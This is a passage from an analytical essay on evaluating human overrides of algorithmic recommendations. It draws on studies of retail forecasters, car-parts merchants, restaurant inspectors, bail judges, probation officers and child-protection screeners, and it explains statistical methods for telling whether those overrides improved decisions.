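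The retailer's results looked far worse, with upward adjustments raising its average percentage error from 32% to 65%. But Fildes and Goodwin found that the retailer's forecasters were often choosing stock levels rather than predicting sales. They might raise a forecast of 500 to 550 because 550 units in stock would cover all but the most extreme demand. They called this number a forecast, and the researchers had scored it as one. We therefore cannot tell from the error figures whether these overrides were good decisions. The retailer had never worked out how much spare stock was worth paying for, so nobody could judge them as stocking decisions either.

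### Merchants at a car-parts retailer

Both forecasts for sunscreen can be checked against the same sales, but a shop that keeps a slow-selling part on the shelf never learns what it would have earned by removing it. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) reports an experiment that avoided this problem by keeping such parts in some stores and removing them in others.

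The retailer sold replacement car parts across the United States. Its algorithm predicted demand from data such as local car registrations, the weather and each part's sales history, and flagged parts for removal from particular stores. The merchants who chose the stock could keep a flagged part, and they overrode 71.24% of the recommendations, according to Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022) in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*.

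For 12 months, the retailer followed the merchants' overrides in some stores and ignored them in others chosen at random. For each part in the main analysis, about 15% of the stores followed the algorithm and the rest followed the merchant. Because each part appeared in both groups of stores, the merchants' choice of difficult parts could not distort the comparison.

Kesavan and Kushwaha found that the merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% overall. The overrides lowered profitability for established and declining parts but raised it for parts new to the market. The gain on new parts was more than 23%, according to *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021), an article from Kushwaha's university, George Mason. The overall effect was negative because most parts were not new.

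Suppliers gave the merchants information about new parts that the algorithm did not have. While a car is under warranty, its owner usually gets replacement parts through a dealership, which buys them from the manufacturer. Manufacturers therefore see which parts are failing long before an independent retailer has any sales history. The researchers learned in interviews that merchants and suppliers exchanged this sort of news all the time.

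This explanation fits the results well, but the experiment did not record what each merchant knew about each part. Merchants might also have done better with new parts simply because the algorithm did worse on them. The overall loss is less certain than the gain on new parts, because it was statistically significant only at the 10% level in several of the robustness checks.

In a second experiment, merchants could change the forecast that went into an inventory algorithm, and the algorithm then calculated how much to stock. Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele found in *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* that these changes raised profitability by an average of 4.92% compared with full automation.

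Comparing the two experiments suggests that merchants do better when they correct one input than when they veto the final decision. But the experiments tested different decisions and different algorithms, and neither randomly assigned merchants to correct an input or veto a decision. The second result also averages effects that varied widely across products. Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele's web appendix, which covers 17,476 products and 24 merchants, divides the products into tenths by the gross margin they earned the previous year. The top two tenths accounted for about 97% of the net gain in profit. In three of the lower tenths, the merchants' changes reduced profit.

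Changes in accuracy did not always match changes in profit. Merchants' changes reduced the average squared forecast error by about 61% for new products but left it almost the same for established ones. They raised profit more for products from large suppliers than for those from small suppliers, although accuracy improved about equally for both groups. A company that evaluates overrides only by forecast error could therefore misjudge their value.

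### How often a correction has to be right

A manager who moves forecasts in the right direction more often than not can still make them worse overall. Suppose an algorithm's forecasts are always wrong by 20 units, too high half the time and too low the other half, and the manager always changes them by 10. A change in the right direction cuts the error to 10, and one in the wrong direction raises it to 30. If the company judges forecasts by squared error, which penalises large mistakes more heavily, the squared errors are 100 and 900, compared with 400 for the unchanged forecast. The manager has to choose the right direction 62.5% of the time to break even.

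Kesavan and colleagues give a general version of this condition. Here the error is the algorithm's forecast minus actual demand, and the adjustment is the amount the merchant adds or subtracts. Ignoring any constant bias, adjustments reduce the variance of the errors only if:

covariance of adjustment and error < −½ × variance of adjustment

The covariance is negative when merchants tend to lower forecasts that are too high and raise those that are too low. The variance of the adjustments measures how much variation the merchants introduce. In the second experiment, this variance was about 2,361, so the covariance had to be below −1,181 to pass the test. It was about −2,065, well below that threshold.

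The merchants' average adjustment was close to zero, so they weren't just correcting an algorithm that always forecast too high or too low. A company should check for such a constant bias, because it can fix that in the software without any information the algorithm lacks.

### Costs and facts the ordering system ignores

An override can be worthwhile without improving a forecast if the system ignores a cost that the worker has to deal with. Van Donselaar and colleagues studied managers at a supermarket chain who regularly moved the system's suggested orders from busy days to quieter ones. The system ignored the cost of the staff time needed to unpack deliveries and fill the shelves. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet summarise the study as concluding that managers' discretion may raise profits because the managers have better information.

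The evidence for higher profits is less direct than in the car-parts experiment. Van Donselaar and colleagues inferred the managers' reasons from patterns in their orders, and did not require a randomly chosen set of stores to accept the suggested orders. A before-and-after comparison that counted only the cost of holding stock could still mislead a company, because ordering earlier would look like a mistake. The company would have to put a price on staff time before comparing the two orders.

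Workers can also know things the system does not and have interests the company does not share. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet describe research by Sun and colleagues (2022) in the warehouses of the Chinese retailer Alibaba, where an algorithm recommended a box size for each order. The algorithm did not know which items could be folded or squashed, so workers could sometimes use a smaller box than it suggested. At other times they chose a larger box, and the researchers suspected they did this to save effort.

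A single override rate would combine these two behaviours, so the company needs to count overrides in each direction separately. Alibaba also acted on the pattern by changing the recommended boxes for orders that workers were likely to repack. The rate at which workers rejected recommendations then fell by 19.3%, and packing time fell by 4.5%.

### Restaurant inspectors

Inspectors in a large American city rejected many data-driven recommendations and seem to have gained little by doing so. Kim, Glaeser and colleagues (2024) found in *Decision authority and the returns to algorithms* that algorithms predicted health violations better than inspectors did, but that the city's decisions did not improve. An earlier working paper with the same title, by Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues, gives the details.

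The city ran the pilot for eight weeks in early 2016. Each inspector listed restaurants in the order they intended to visit them. The city ranked restaurants in two other ways, by their average number of past violations and by a machine-learning model that added data from the review site Yelp. It then combined the top restaurants from all three rankings into one list, shuffled it and asked inspectors to work down it. Inspectors knew that some of the added restaurants were chosen using data, but the city did not mention an algorithm.

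The inspectors departed from the list, visiting 58% of the restaurants that only they had ranked in the top 20 and less than 30% of those that only one of the algorithms had ranked there. Restaurants that only the inspectors had ranked highly averaged 6.8 violation points, while those the algorithms had ranked highly averaged about five more, equal to one additional violation of the most serious type. The simple average of past violations did about as well as the machine-learning model, although the sample was too small to rule out a sizeable difference.

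A violation is easy to see once an inspector is in the kitchen, but inspectors visited only 361 of the 1,042 restaurants on their lists, and the study has no data on violations at the rest. Its outcomes are therefore selective. If inspectors had picked the dirtiest restaurants from the algorithms' suggestions, the algorithms would look better than they were. Glaeser and colleagues tested for this by comparing ranks, and found that inspectors had not favoured the restaurants the algorithms ranked highest. But that comparison could not detect an inspector choosing the dirtier of two equally ranked kitchens because they knew its chef had just left, so the size of the algorithms' advantage is uncertain.

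The inspectors most often explained their overrides by saying that the list ignored travel distance. But an algorithm-ranked restaurant was often closer than the one they visited next. The inspectors also did not significantly favour restaurants that were more overdue for inspection, more popular or more likely to have serious violations.

Instead, they seem to have followed rules of thumb about which restaurants are dirty. The restaurants they prioritised had been open for 7.3 years on average, compared with 1.7 and 3.2 years for those the two algorithms prioritised. An agency can add a restaurant's age to a model and test it, so their choices look more like a different weighing of recorded facts than the use of outside information.

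Inspectors could, in principle, have information the algorithm lacks. A manager in another city told the researchers that restaurants near a baseball stadium may need more inspections around the start of the season, when they are busiest. The pilot had no record of why inspectors overrode the algorithm, so the researchers could not separate overrides based on facts like this from those based on a general belief about old restaurants.

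### Overrides of risk levels in corrections

Probation services often use a scoring tool to rate a person's risk of reoffending, and let officers change the rating. Both ratings can later be checked against whether the person was arrested again. *Examining Overrides of Risk Classifications for Offenders on Federal Supervision* (Cohen, Pendergast and VanBenschoten, 2016) made this comparison for the tool used in the American federal system. Officers changed the rating for about one person in ten, and nearly always raised it. The revised ratings predicted reoffending less well than the originals, because people whose rating was raised tended to reoffend at rates closer to those of their original risk category.

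Wormith, Hogg and Guzzo (2012) reached a similar conclusion about a different tool in Ontario, Canada. Officers there overrode the tool more often for people convicted of sexual offences, and the overrides made its predictions worse.

Many of the federal overrides followed a policy of supervising certain people more closely, including those convicted of sexual offences. An officer who raises a rating for this reason may agree that the person is unlikely to reoffend but consider the possible harm too serious to risk. As with the retailer's stock targets, the rating then reflects a goal as well as a prediction. If officers recorded the supervision decision separately from the risk rating, the service could judge each one properly.

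A higher rating can also change the outcome. Closer supervision may prevent some offences, making a correct override look unnecessary, or it may help officers catch breaches they would otherwise have missed. A before-and-after comparison is less conclusive here than for sunscreen, because the rating affects what the officer does next.

### Testing whether judgements contain outside information

Workers can have useful outside information and still make worse decisions than an algorithm. An agency that only compares their accuracy will not find it. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, propose a test that looks for the information directly. It works as follows:

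1. Find pairs of past cases whose model inputs are the same or nearly the same.
2. Measure how well the workers' judgements match the outcomes across all the pairs.
3. For each pair, toss a coin to decide whether to swap the two judgements, so that each case may get the judgement the worker made about the other.
4. Measure the accuracy again, and repeat the coin tosses many times.

If the workers know nothing relevant beyond the inputs, the swaps should not systematically change accuracy, because the two cases in each pair look alike. If accuracy nearly always falls, the workers were distinguishing between cases whose inputs look identical.

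Suppose two emergency patients have the same recorded inputs. The doctor admits one and sends the other home, and only the admitted patient turns out to need hospital care. Swapping the decisions would turn two correct decisions into two mistakes. If the doctor made the same decision for both patients, or both had the same outcome, a swap would leave the number of mistakes unchanged, so such pairs do not affect the result.

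Suppose ten pairs differ in both respects, and the doctor got nine of them the right way round. Random swapping would do at least as well only 11 times in 1,024, or about 1% of the time. This would be good evidence that the doctor knew something the inputs did not contain.

Alur and colleagues applied the test to doctors' decisions about which emergency patients with acute gastrointestinal bleeding to admit. A standard checklist, the Glasgow-Blatchford score, helps doctors decide by combining facts such as blood pressure and blood test results. The doctors' decisions passed the test, which indicates that the doctors used information the score does not include. Overall, though, the score was arguably more accurate than the doctors' decisions.

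The hospital would therefore gain little by letting doctors override the score more freely, but it would lose useful information by ignoring them. It would do better to find out what the doctors noticed and combine that with the score. The test does not show what they noticed, so somebody has to ask them or watch them work.

The pairs have to be very similar for the test to work. If one patient is 50 and the other is 80, a doctor who responds only to age will seem to have extra information even though age is in the records. An agency with hundreds of inputs may find few close pairs. Decisions can also affect outcomes. For example, hospital staff may give an admitted patient a treatment the patient would not have received at home. Asking workers to record a prediction before they decide would help, but the decision could still affect the outcome.

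### Using workers' adjustments as model inputs

Once outcomes are available, an organisation can learn how much weight to give a worker's outside information. *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* proposed asking people for an adjustment instead of their own forecast, and tested the idea on predictions of how long surgery would take. *Algorithmic Decision-Making Safeguarded by Human Knowledge* (Chen, Hu and Li, 2022) describes the method as feeding the person's adjustment into the prediction algorithm. People can improve the result this way even if their own forecasts are less accurate than the algorithm's.

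In an invented example, an algorithm predicts that an operation will take 120 minutes. The surgeon knows that the patient has scar tissue from an earlier operation, which is not recorded in the algorithm's data, and asks for 30 more minutes. If the hospital treats this request as an override, it books 150 minutes. If it treats the request as an input, it first checks how long operations took when this surgeon asked for 30 more minutes in the past. If they ran an average of 20 minutes longer than the algorithm had predicted, the hospital books 140 minutes.

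This correction deals with both exaggeration and double counting. If the algorithm's inputs already include the patient's second operation, its prediction may include some of the extra time. The surgeon's past adjustments will then have been too large on average, and the algorithm will learn to give them less weight. If a surgeon's adjustments have been unrelated to the actual times, the weight should fall to about zero.

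Students and online workers made the predictions in the experiments. Practising surgeons have much richer information, but they might learn to exaggerate their adjustments if they knew the hospital would shrink them. The method needs many past adjustments with known outcomes, and it may give too little weight to a rare fact, such as a broken leg, that would justify a much larger change than usual. A hospital could let surgeons override the revised booking in such cases and record the reason.

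### Conditions that separate helpful from harmful overrides

The overrides that helped in these studies were mostly based on specific facts the algorithm did not have. Merchants had heard from suppliers which new parts were failing, and warehouse workers could see that a coat would fold. The inspectors' beliefs about older restaurants and the forecasters' small changes had much weaker support.

Chen and colleagues use a mathematical model in which a manager sets a limit on an algorithm's decision. For instance, an algorithm may recommend a petrol price of $5.10 a gallon, but the manager caps it at $5.00 because a nearby station charges $4.80. If more data keeps bringing the algorithm closer to the best price, a fixed human limit usually stops being useful once there is enough data. The limit can still help when the algorithm has a problem that more of the same data would not solve, such as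 ignoring competitors, assuming the wrong relationship between price and demand, or receiving corrupted data.

The car-parts results fit this account. Merchants improved on the algorithm for new parts, where it had little sales history, but their overrides lost money for established parts, where it had years of data. A retailer could therefore let merchants override the algorithm freely for new parts, but require them to cite a specific fact, such as a supplier's warning, when they override it for established ones.

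Overrides also did better when workers changed something they knew about and left the rest of the calculation to the algorithm. Merchants who adjusted the demand forecast did not also have to calculate stock levels for every store. The retailer's forecasters instead tried to predict sales and choose a safe stock level in one step, and nobody could tell whether they had done either well.

When decisions form a sequence, overrides can interfere with later recommendations. An ordering system might suggest a small delivery on Monday because it plans a large one on Wednesday. If the manager accepts the first and cancels the second, the shelves may be emptier than if the manager had followed the whole plan or the usual routine. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that even rare departures from a recommended plan can make results much worse than either following it fully or keeping the old practice.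 A company therefore has to compare whole sequences of decisions, because each override may look harmless on its own.

A company that restricts overrides to the kinds of cases where they have helped should check the rule on new cases. If it divides past decisions in enough ways, some group of overrides will look successful by chance. Fildes and colleagues guarded against this by developing their statistical models on part of each company's forecasting records and testing them on the rest. A retailer could do the same by choosing its rule from one year's overrides and measuring profit or forecast error the next year.

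## Measuring overrides when some outcomes are never seen

A judge who detains a defendant before trial never learns whether that person would have come back to court if released, whereas a shop learns how many umbrellas it sold whichever forecast it followed. To evaluate overrides when outcomes are missing, as in the judge's case, researchers have to estimate them from other cases or run an experiment.

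### Two ways of releasing 80 defendants

Suppose a judge decides 100 bail cases and releases 80 of the defendants, and 14 of them commit an offence or miss a court date. The judge's failure rate is 14 out of 80, or 17.5%. An algorithm that also released 80 people would agree with the judge about most of them:

| Judge | Algorithm | Defendants | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releases | Releases | 70 | 10 |
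| Releases | Detains | 10 | 4 |
| Detains | Releases | 10 | Unknown |
| Detains | Detains | 10 | Unknown, but neither rate depends on them |

The algorithm's failures are the ten in the first row plus however many there would have been in the third. Its failure rate is therefore between 12.5%, if nobody in the third row would have failed, and 25%, if all of them would have. The judge's rate of 17.5% falls inside that range, so nobody can tell from these records whether the judge or the algorithm chose better.

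Of the 70 people whom both would release, 10 failed, a rate of 14.3%. Using this rate for the algorithm assumes that the ten people the judge detained were as safe as the ones the judge let go, but the judge may have had good reason to detain them. Statisticians call this error selection bias.

The judge detained ten people the algorithm would have released and released ten it would have detained, four of whom failed. This swap helped only if more than four of the detained people would have failed if released. Suppose other judges released similar defendants, and 30% of them failed. At that rate, three of the ten detained people would have failed, and the algorithm's failure rate would have been 13 out of 80, or 16.25%, which is lower than the judge's.

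However, the other judges were also choosing whom to release. Suppose they released only the safer-looking half of these defendants, and 60% of the half they detained would have failed. The average for the whole group is then 45%, not 30%. The algorithm's rate becomes about 18.1%, and the judge did better after all. A researcher who uses results from other judges therefore has to correct for those judges' choices too.

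### Learning from lenient judges

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, developed a way to make this correction. For each judge, they calculate:

difference = judge's misconduct rate − algorithm's misconduct rate at the same release rate

Misconduct means missing court or being rearrested before the case ends, and the rate covers only people who are released. A positive difference means the judge did worse than the algorithm alone.

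The release rates have to match because a strict judge can have a low misconduct rate without being good at prediction. A judge who follows the algorithm's ranking but releases only the safest 60 people out of 100 will probably see less misconduct than an algorithm that releases 80, because the judge's threshold is stricter, even though the judge has no better information. An algorithm that also releases 60 would release the same people, so its misconduct rate would equal the judge's.

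Court records show the judge's failure rate directly. The algorithm's rate is harder to find. It is how often people with scores at or below some cutoff would fail if all of them were released, but judges have detained some of those people, so their outcomes are unknown.

Researchers can estimate the failure rate for everyone below the cutoff because the court assigns judges to cases almost at random. Judges working comparable shifts therefore see similar defendants. If one judge released everyone below the cutoff, that judge's results would show the failure rate for the whole group, including people whom stricter judges would have detained.

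If no judge releases everyone below the cutoff, the researchers extrapolate from the judges' observed rates. Suppose one judge releases 70% of the people below the cutoff, and 11% of those released commit misconduct. A second releases 80%, with 12% committing misconduct, and a third releases 90%, with 13%. A straight line through these points reaches 14% at a release rate of 100%, which is the algorithm's estimated misconduct rate at this cutoff. If the people below the cutoff make up 80% of all defendants, the researchers can compare this estimate with the misconduct rate of any judge who releases 80% of all defendants. If that judge's rate is 17%, the difference is +3 percentage points.

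The researchers repeat this for many cutoffs so that they can compare every judge's rate with a rate for the algorithm. They then adjust for chance, since a judge with few cases can look very good or very bad through luck.

### Bail judges in a large American city

Angelova and colleagues applied the method to 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided in a mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The city's algorithm used age, criminal history, current charges and similar facts to give each defendant two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest. It recommended detention for defendants who scored 6 on new-arrest risk, about 16% of cases, and release for everyone else.

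Judges overrode 12% of the algorithm's recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain. They usually decided before the hearing, using a written report that listed the algorithm's inputs along with facts the algorithm did not use, such as the defendant's address and an officer's notes on mental illness. The researchers had copies of these reports, so they could see most of the information that the judges had but the algorithm did not.

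The problem in the invented example was severe in the real data. Under the two most extreme assumptions, that no detained defendant would have failed and that all would have, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0% to 98%.

The estimates based on random assignment are much more informative. On average, judges raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points compared with the algorithm at the same release rate, or about 300 more cases a year. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and 10% did better. The algorithm was a simple points system. A more complex machine-learning model lowered misconduct by another 0.4 percentage points, and an estimated 95% of judges did worse than that model.

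The researchers also compared judges with a lottery that released defendants at random. The lottery's expected misconduct rate would be the same however many people it released, and the researchers estimated it at 14.7%. The rate among defendants the judges released was 15.9%. These figures imply that only about 9% of the people the judges detained would have committed misconduct if released, so the judges seem to have been detaining people who were safer than average. Sixty-nine percent of judges did worse than the lottery.

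It is quite safe to conclude that most judges did worse than the algorithm, because the 90% estimate has a standard error of only 6 points. The comparison with the lottery is less certain. The 69% estimate has a standard error of 14 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval from about 42% to 97%, so the share of judges who did worse than chance could be under half.

These results also measure each judge's overall performance rather than the quality of individual overrides. A judge's misconduct rate covers everyone the judge released, including the many people for whom the judge followed the recommendation. A judge in the 90% may have made some very good overrides but more than offset them with bad ones. The estimates for individual judges are too imprecise for a court to rank judges, but performance did persist. Judges predicted from earlier cases to be one point worse than the algorithm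 were on average about 0.7 points worse in later cases.

The version Angelova and colleagues published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025 gives the same 90% and 10% figures in its abstract and reports that most judges' overrides were no better than random. The other figures here, including the 2.4 points and the 69%, come from the 2023 working paper.

### What the bail estimates assume

The method depends on judges receiving comparable defendants. In this city, a core group of judges worked the daytime shifts while others covered nights and weekends, so the researchers adjusted for the shift and time. After this adjustment, they found no systematic differences between judges in the defendants' recorded characteristics.

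Extending the line to 100% also has to be reasonable, and it might not be if lenient judges were better at choosing whom to release. The defendants they released would have low misconduct rates because of that skill, so the line would end too low and the algorithm would look better than it was. Angelova and colleagues report that skilled judges were spread evenly across the range of release rates, but they used the same line to identify the skilled judges.

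In another, more reassuring check, the researchers extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge at each cutoff, then made best-case and worst-case assumptions about the remaining defendants. The assumptions had only a small gap to cover, because at the lower cutoffs at least one judge had generally released everyone. At least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm.

Finally, the method assumes that judges are trying only to prevent misconduct. If a judge released a risky defendant who had children to look after, the method would treat any later misconduct as a mistake in prediction. The law in this city allows bail judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, which makes the assumption more plausible. The results were also similar when the researchers counted only missed court dates, counted only new arrests, or weighted each offence by its cost to society. But judges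 may pursue several goals when they sentence someone, so researchers using the method on sentencing could not tell whether a judge was bad at prediction or had a different goal.

### What the better judges knew

To find out why some judges did better, Angelova and colleagues divided them into two groups. They called a judge "high-skill" if the estimated probability that the judge did worse than the algorithm was below 90%, so this group may include some judges who were slightly worse than the algorithm. On average, the high-skill judges had misconduct rates 1.5 points lower than the algorithm's, while the other judges' rates were 3.5 points higher.

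Both groups used the algorithm's inputs in much the same way. They overrode recommendations about equally often, and for defendants with similar recorded facts. The researchers then trained a model to predict each group's release decisions from those inputs alone, which shows how the judges would have done if they had responded to the inputs as they usually did and used no other information. The high-skill judges did better than the model of their decisions, and the other judges did worse than theirs. Outside information therefore seems to have improved the high-skill judges' decisions and worsened those of the others.

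A survey gives some idea of which information mattered. The 28 judges who replied rated the importance of 19 factors in deciding whether to impose money bail. The high-skill judges gave more weight to defendants' mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, none of which the algorithm used. The other judges gave more weight to demographic facts, mainly race.

These survey results are only suggestive. Fewer than half of the judges answered, and each of the two differences was only about twice its standard error. The question was about money bail, and judges may consider different facts when deciding whether to override a recommendation.

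The court records show more about which information misled judges. Lower-skill judges were less likely than high-skill judges to release people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although neither fact predicted misconduct well. An out-of-state address, like the rain in Meehl's cinema example, has a likelihood ratio close to 1. Lower-skill judges were also more likely to release people whom officers had flagged for an aggravating factor, such as a threat to a victim, even though these flags did predict misconduct.

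The lower-skill judges also reacted to events unrelated to the defendant. After they heard the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release, their release rate for other defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts. High-skill judges' release rates hardly changed. Across all the judges, the extra detentions brought no detectable fall in misconduct.

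Years of experience did not predict skill, but former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the high-skill group.

The two groups also attached different conditions to release, which makes it harder to say how outside information helped. High-skill judges were 9.3 percentage points more likely to impose a drug or alcohol condition and 12.8 points more likely to order supervision. If treatment prevents offences, a judge who learns about a defendant's addiction and orders treatment will see less misconduct among released defendants without being any better at choosing whom to release. The information would still be valuable for deciding what help the defendant needs. A court that gave such judges more freedom to override the algorithm without funding treatment might lose this benefit.

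### Wrong scores at the Allegheny hotline

The glitch in the Allegheny screening tool allowed researchers to study overrides differently, because they could later correct the model's inputs and recalculate the score. Fogliato and colleagues compared the corrected score with the one screeners saw. To test whether overrides were corrective, they checked whether screeners were less likely to follow a wrong score than a right one.

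The main fault was that some database queries returned zeros instead of a family's real figures. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cheng and Chouldechova, 2022) reports that screeners did not know about the fault and that the county did not fix it until February 2019. The displayed scores tended to be too low, though often not by much.

Suppose 200 reports display a score of 10. For 100 of them the correct score is 10, and for the other 100 it is 16. Screeners who relied only on the displayed score would investigate the same share of both groups. If they investigate 40% of the first group and 55% of the second, they must be responding to something the displayed score did not reflect.

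The real screeners did respond this way. Fogliato and colleagues found that they followed wrong scores less often than correct ones and avoided closing a report just because its score was too low. Their decisions had moved closer to the tool's scores after the county introduced it, so they were not simply ignoring it. Fogliato and colleagues did find a slight tendency to follow wrong scores when closing a report required a supervisor's approval.

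This is good evidence that workers can protect families from a data error, but weaker evidence that they can improve on a model that is working properly, because it uses the model's own corrected score as the standard. A score of 16 can be the right output for a family's records and still be wrong about the child. Investigators' findings, such as whether the family needed services, would be a more direct check, but they exist only for reports that screeners sent on for investigation.

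The errors were also not random. An incorrect zero is furthest off when the correct number is large, so families with long histories were more likely to get scores that were too low. Their latest calls may also have been more alarming. If so, a screener who reacted only to the caller's story could appear to be correcting the score without having noticed the family's history. Researchers can adjust for recorded differences between families, but the record of a call's allegations leaves out much of what the caller said.

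The screeners could also see the correct records in another county system, so they only had to notice that the score did not match the file. The finding does not show that screeners can judge how much a grandmother's arrival or a custody feud should change the estimated risk.

Some scores also changed because the information behind them had changed. For example, a different person might be recorded as the alleged perpetrator by the time the researchers recalculated the score. The later score may then include information the screener could not have had during the call, although Fogliato and colleagues expected this to have a smaller effect than the zeros.

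### Experience and the glitch

Cheng and Chouldechova tested whether experienced screeners spot wrong scores more easily, using referrals from December 2016 to July 2018 for which they had both the displayed and the corrected scores. They defined senior screeners as those who had handled at least 300 referrals before the county introduced the tool and at least 300 afterwards. Junior screeners had started after the tool was introduced and had handled at least 300.

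The study found no evidence that experience affected screeners' ability to compensate for the errors. Screeners of all kinds were more likely to investigate when the displayed score was too low. Experience may not have mattered because checking a family's file takes little of it, but there may also have been too little data to detect a difference.

Experience did affect how screeners used the tool in general. Junior screeners' decisions followed the scores more closely than senior screeners' decisions did. Senior screeners also investigated far more reports, even when the score and other recorded details of the case were the same.

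The senior screeners may have had a lower threshold for investigating rather than better information, perhaps because they learned the job when the office had different habits. An agency could look into this by asking both groups to estimate the risk in the same past reports, separately from deciding whether to investigate. If their estimates agree but their decisions differ, the groups are using different thresholds.

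### Trials of access to a score

In the bail study, every judge saw the algorithm's recommendation, and the researchers estimated what would have happened if the court had always followed it. In child protection trials, workers were given the score in some cases but not in others, which measures the effect of having access to it. To measure the effect of overrides, a trial would also need a group of cases in which the agency followed the algorithm whatever the workers thought, as the car-parts retailer did in some of its stores.

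Grimon and Mills (*Better Together?*) ran the largest trial of this kind to report on children's health. The trial had a sample of 4,681 and involved about 170 workers, who met in teams of around five to decide which reports to investigate. For a randomly chosen set of families, the team could open a score that predicted the child's risk of removal from home. Teams did not have to open it, but did in at least 73% of decisions.

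The researchers used hospital records from across the state because a child who breaks an arm will usually appear in them whether or not the agency investigated the family. Investigators' findings would have been available only for the roughly 30% of reports that teams chose to investigate.

Children in the group with access to the score had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. A combined index of harm, based on conditions associated with maltreatment, was 0.05 standard deviations lower. The exact size of the benefit is uncertain, because the January 2025 version of *Better Together?* put the reduction in injury admissions at 29%.

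The agency investigated about the same number of families with the tool as without it, but it chose different ones. Investigations increased among children who later came to harm and decreased among healthier children. They did not increase among children with high scores, so the benefit did not come from teams simply following the score. Meeting notes indicate that access to the score led teams to talk more about facts it did not capture, such as who was living in the home and what had changed since earlier reports.

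One explanation is that teams considered how much good an investigation would do as well as the danger to the child. Suppose one child has a 30% risk of serious harm, which an investigation would reduce only to 28% because a social worker already visits every week. Another child has a 15% risk, which an investigation would reduce to 5%. If the agency can investigate only one family, it prevents more harm by choosing the second. An auditor who looked only at the risk scores would count that choice as a mistake.

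The trial shows that this county's workers made better decisions with a score than without one. It is less clear whether they also did better than the algorithm would have done alone, because legal and practical obstacles ruled out letting it decide a group of cases. Grimon and Mills instead estimated limits on how well the algorithm could have done, and tested whether a rule forcing teams to investigate the highest-scoring cases would have helped. Both analyses favoured workers with access to the score. This conclusion is less certain than the fall in injuries because it relies on estimates of what would have happened to families if the agency had treated them differently.

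Fitzpatrick and colleagues evaluated a similar tool in a second trial in Douglas County, where taped meetings showed caseworkers explaining away scores they disagreed with. The Centre for Social Data Analytics' *Implementing a Child Welfare Decision Aide in Douglas County* (2019) describes plans for an independent randomised evaluation there. According to *Better Together?*, Fitzpatrick and colleagues found that teams with the score spent slightly less time in discussion and that investigation rates changed somewhat. The pandemic disrupted the trial, and the way it assigned access to the score made effects harder to detect, so it had too little statistical power to show whether children were safer. The lack of a clear benefit is therefore not evidence that the tool failed, and the trial does not estimate whether overrides helped.

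A newer trial, reported by Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026) in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, produced a different pattern. It covered 4,752 referrals in Northampton County, where supervisors used a score to help decide which cases needed closer scrutiny. Access to the score increased foster placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk and changed little for the others. Later reports of maltreatment fell.

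Supervisors in Northampton seem to have moved towards the score, while the teams studied by Grimon and Mills used it to think about other facts. Access to a score can evidently help either way, so an agency cannot infer from a successful trial that its workers' overrides are good, or that they should override less. Some of the fall in later reports could also come from the placements themselves, because a child in foster care no longer lives with the parents whom a neighbour or teacher might have reported.

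Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) reviewed research on AI in judicial decisions and concluded that decision aids have had modest or no effect on pretrial and sentencing decisions. If a score changes few decisions, a trial comparing cases decided with and without access to it will show little difference in outcomes, even if following the score more often would have improved them.

### Hiring managers and doctors

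Employers face the same gap in their evidence as judges, because they see how well people perform only if they hire them. In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) studied managers who could override hiring recommendations. According to Angelova and colleagues, managers who often overrode the recommendations ended up with worse hires overall, which suggests that discretion may have made their decisions less accurate.

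This evidence is about overrides as well as access to a recommendation, but it concerns how often managers overrode the algorithm, so some individual overrides could still have been good. A simple comparison of managers can also be misleading. Suppose a branch in a remote town attracts few applicants whom the algorithm recommends. Its manager has to fill the jobs anyway, so will override often and end up with weaker staff than a manager in a large city, even if both judge applicants equally well. An employer comparing managers should first check that they had similar applicants and vacancies.

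Doctors who depart from guidelines raise a similar question. Angelova and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which Abaluck and others examined guidelines for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Measurable differences in how much patients would benefit did not justify most departures, and many doctors' decisions were no better than random. A 2022 study by Finkelstein and others found that doctors and their close relatives were less likely than other patients to follow medication guidelines. Doctors have little reason to show off when they are the patient, so they may have been acting on real expertise. But their lower adherence does not show that their health improved.

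### Checking a random sample of closed reports

Angelova and colleagues suggest using their method wherever decision-makers receive cases almost at random and have a single, measurable goal, and they mention lending and medical testing as possibilities. A hotline that sends each call to the next free screener would meet the first condition, but extending the line would be difficult. The bail judges released 83% of defendants, and some released over 95%, so the researchers had to extend the line only a short way to reach 100%. If a hotline's screeners investigate around 30% of reports, most of the line would be guesswork.

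Such a hotline could learn more by investigating a random sample of the reports its workers closed against a recommendation to investigate. Suppose investigators visit 50 of these families and find a child in serious danger in 12 of them, or 24%. The agency's threshold for investigating is 20%, so the overrides seem to have been unjustified on average. But with only 50 visits, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 12% to 36%, so the agency cannot be sure. With 600 visits and the same share, the interval would narrow to about 21% to 27%.

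The agency has to choose the families at random. If supervisors pick the closed reports that worry them most, the visits may protect those children, but the agency will overestimate how often overrides go wrong. It can also visit the families supervisors are worried about, as long as it records those visits separately.

Each visit also puts a family through an investigation that a worker had decided against. An agency that cannot justify this could compare the closed reports with later hospital records instead. It would have to wait longer for an answer, and it would miss any harm that never led to treatment.

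## Checking whether overrides bring bias back

Overrides that improve decisions on average can still fall unevenly on different groups. If screeners accept reassuring news about some families more readily than about others, their discretion may restore a bias that the agency hoped a model would reduce. An agency can check for this in three steps:

1. Compare the gap between groups under past practice, under the algorithm alone, and when workers use the algorithm.
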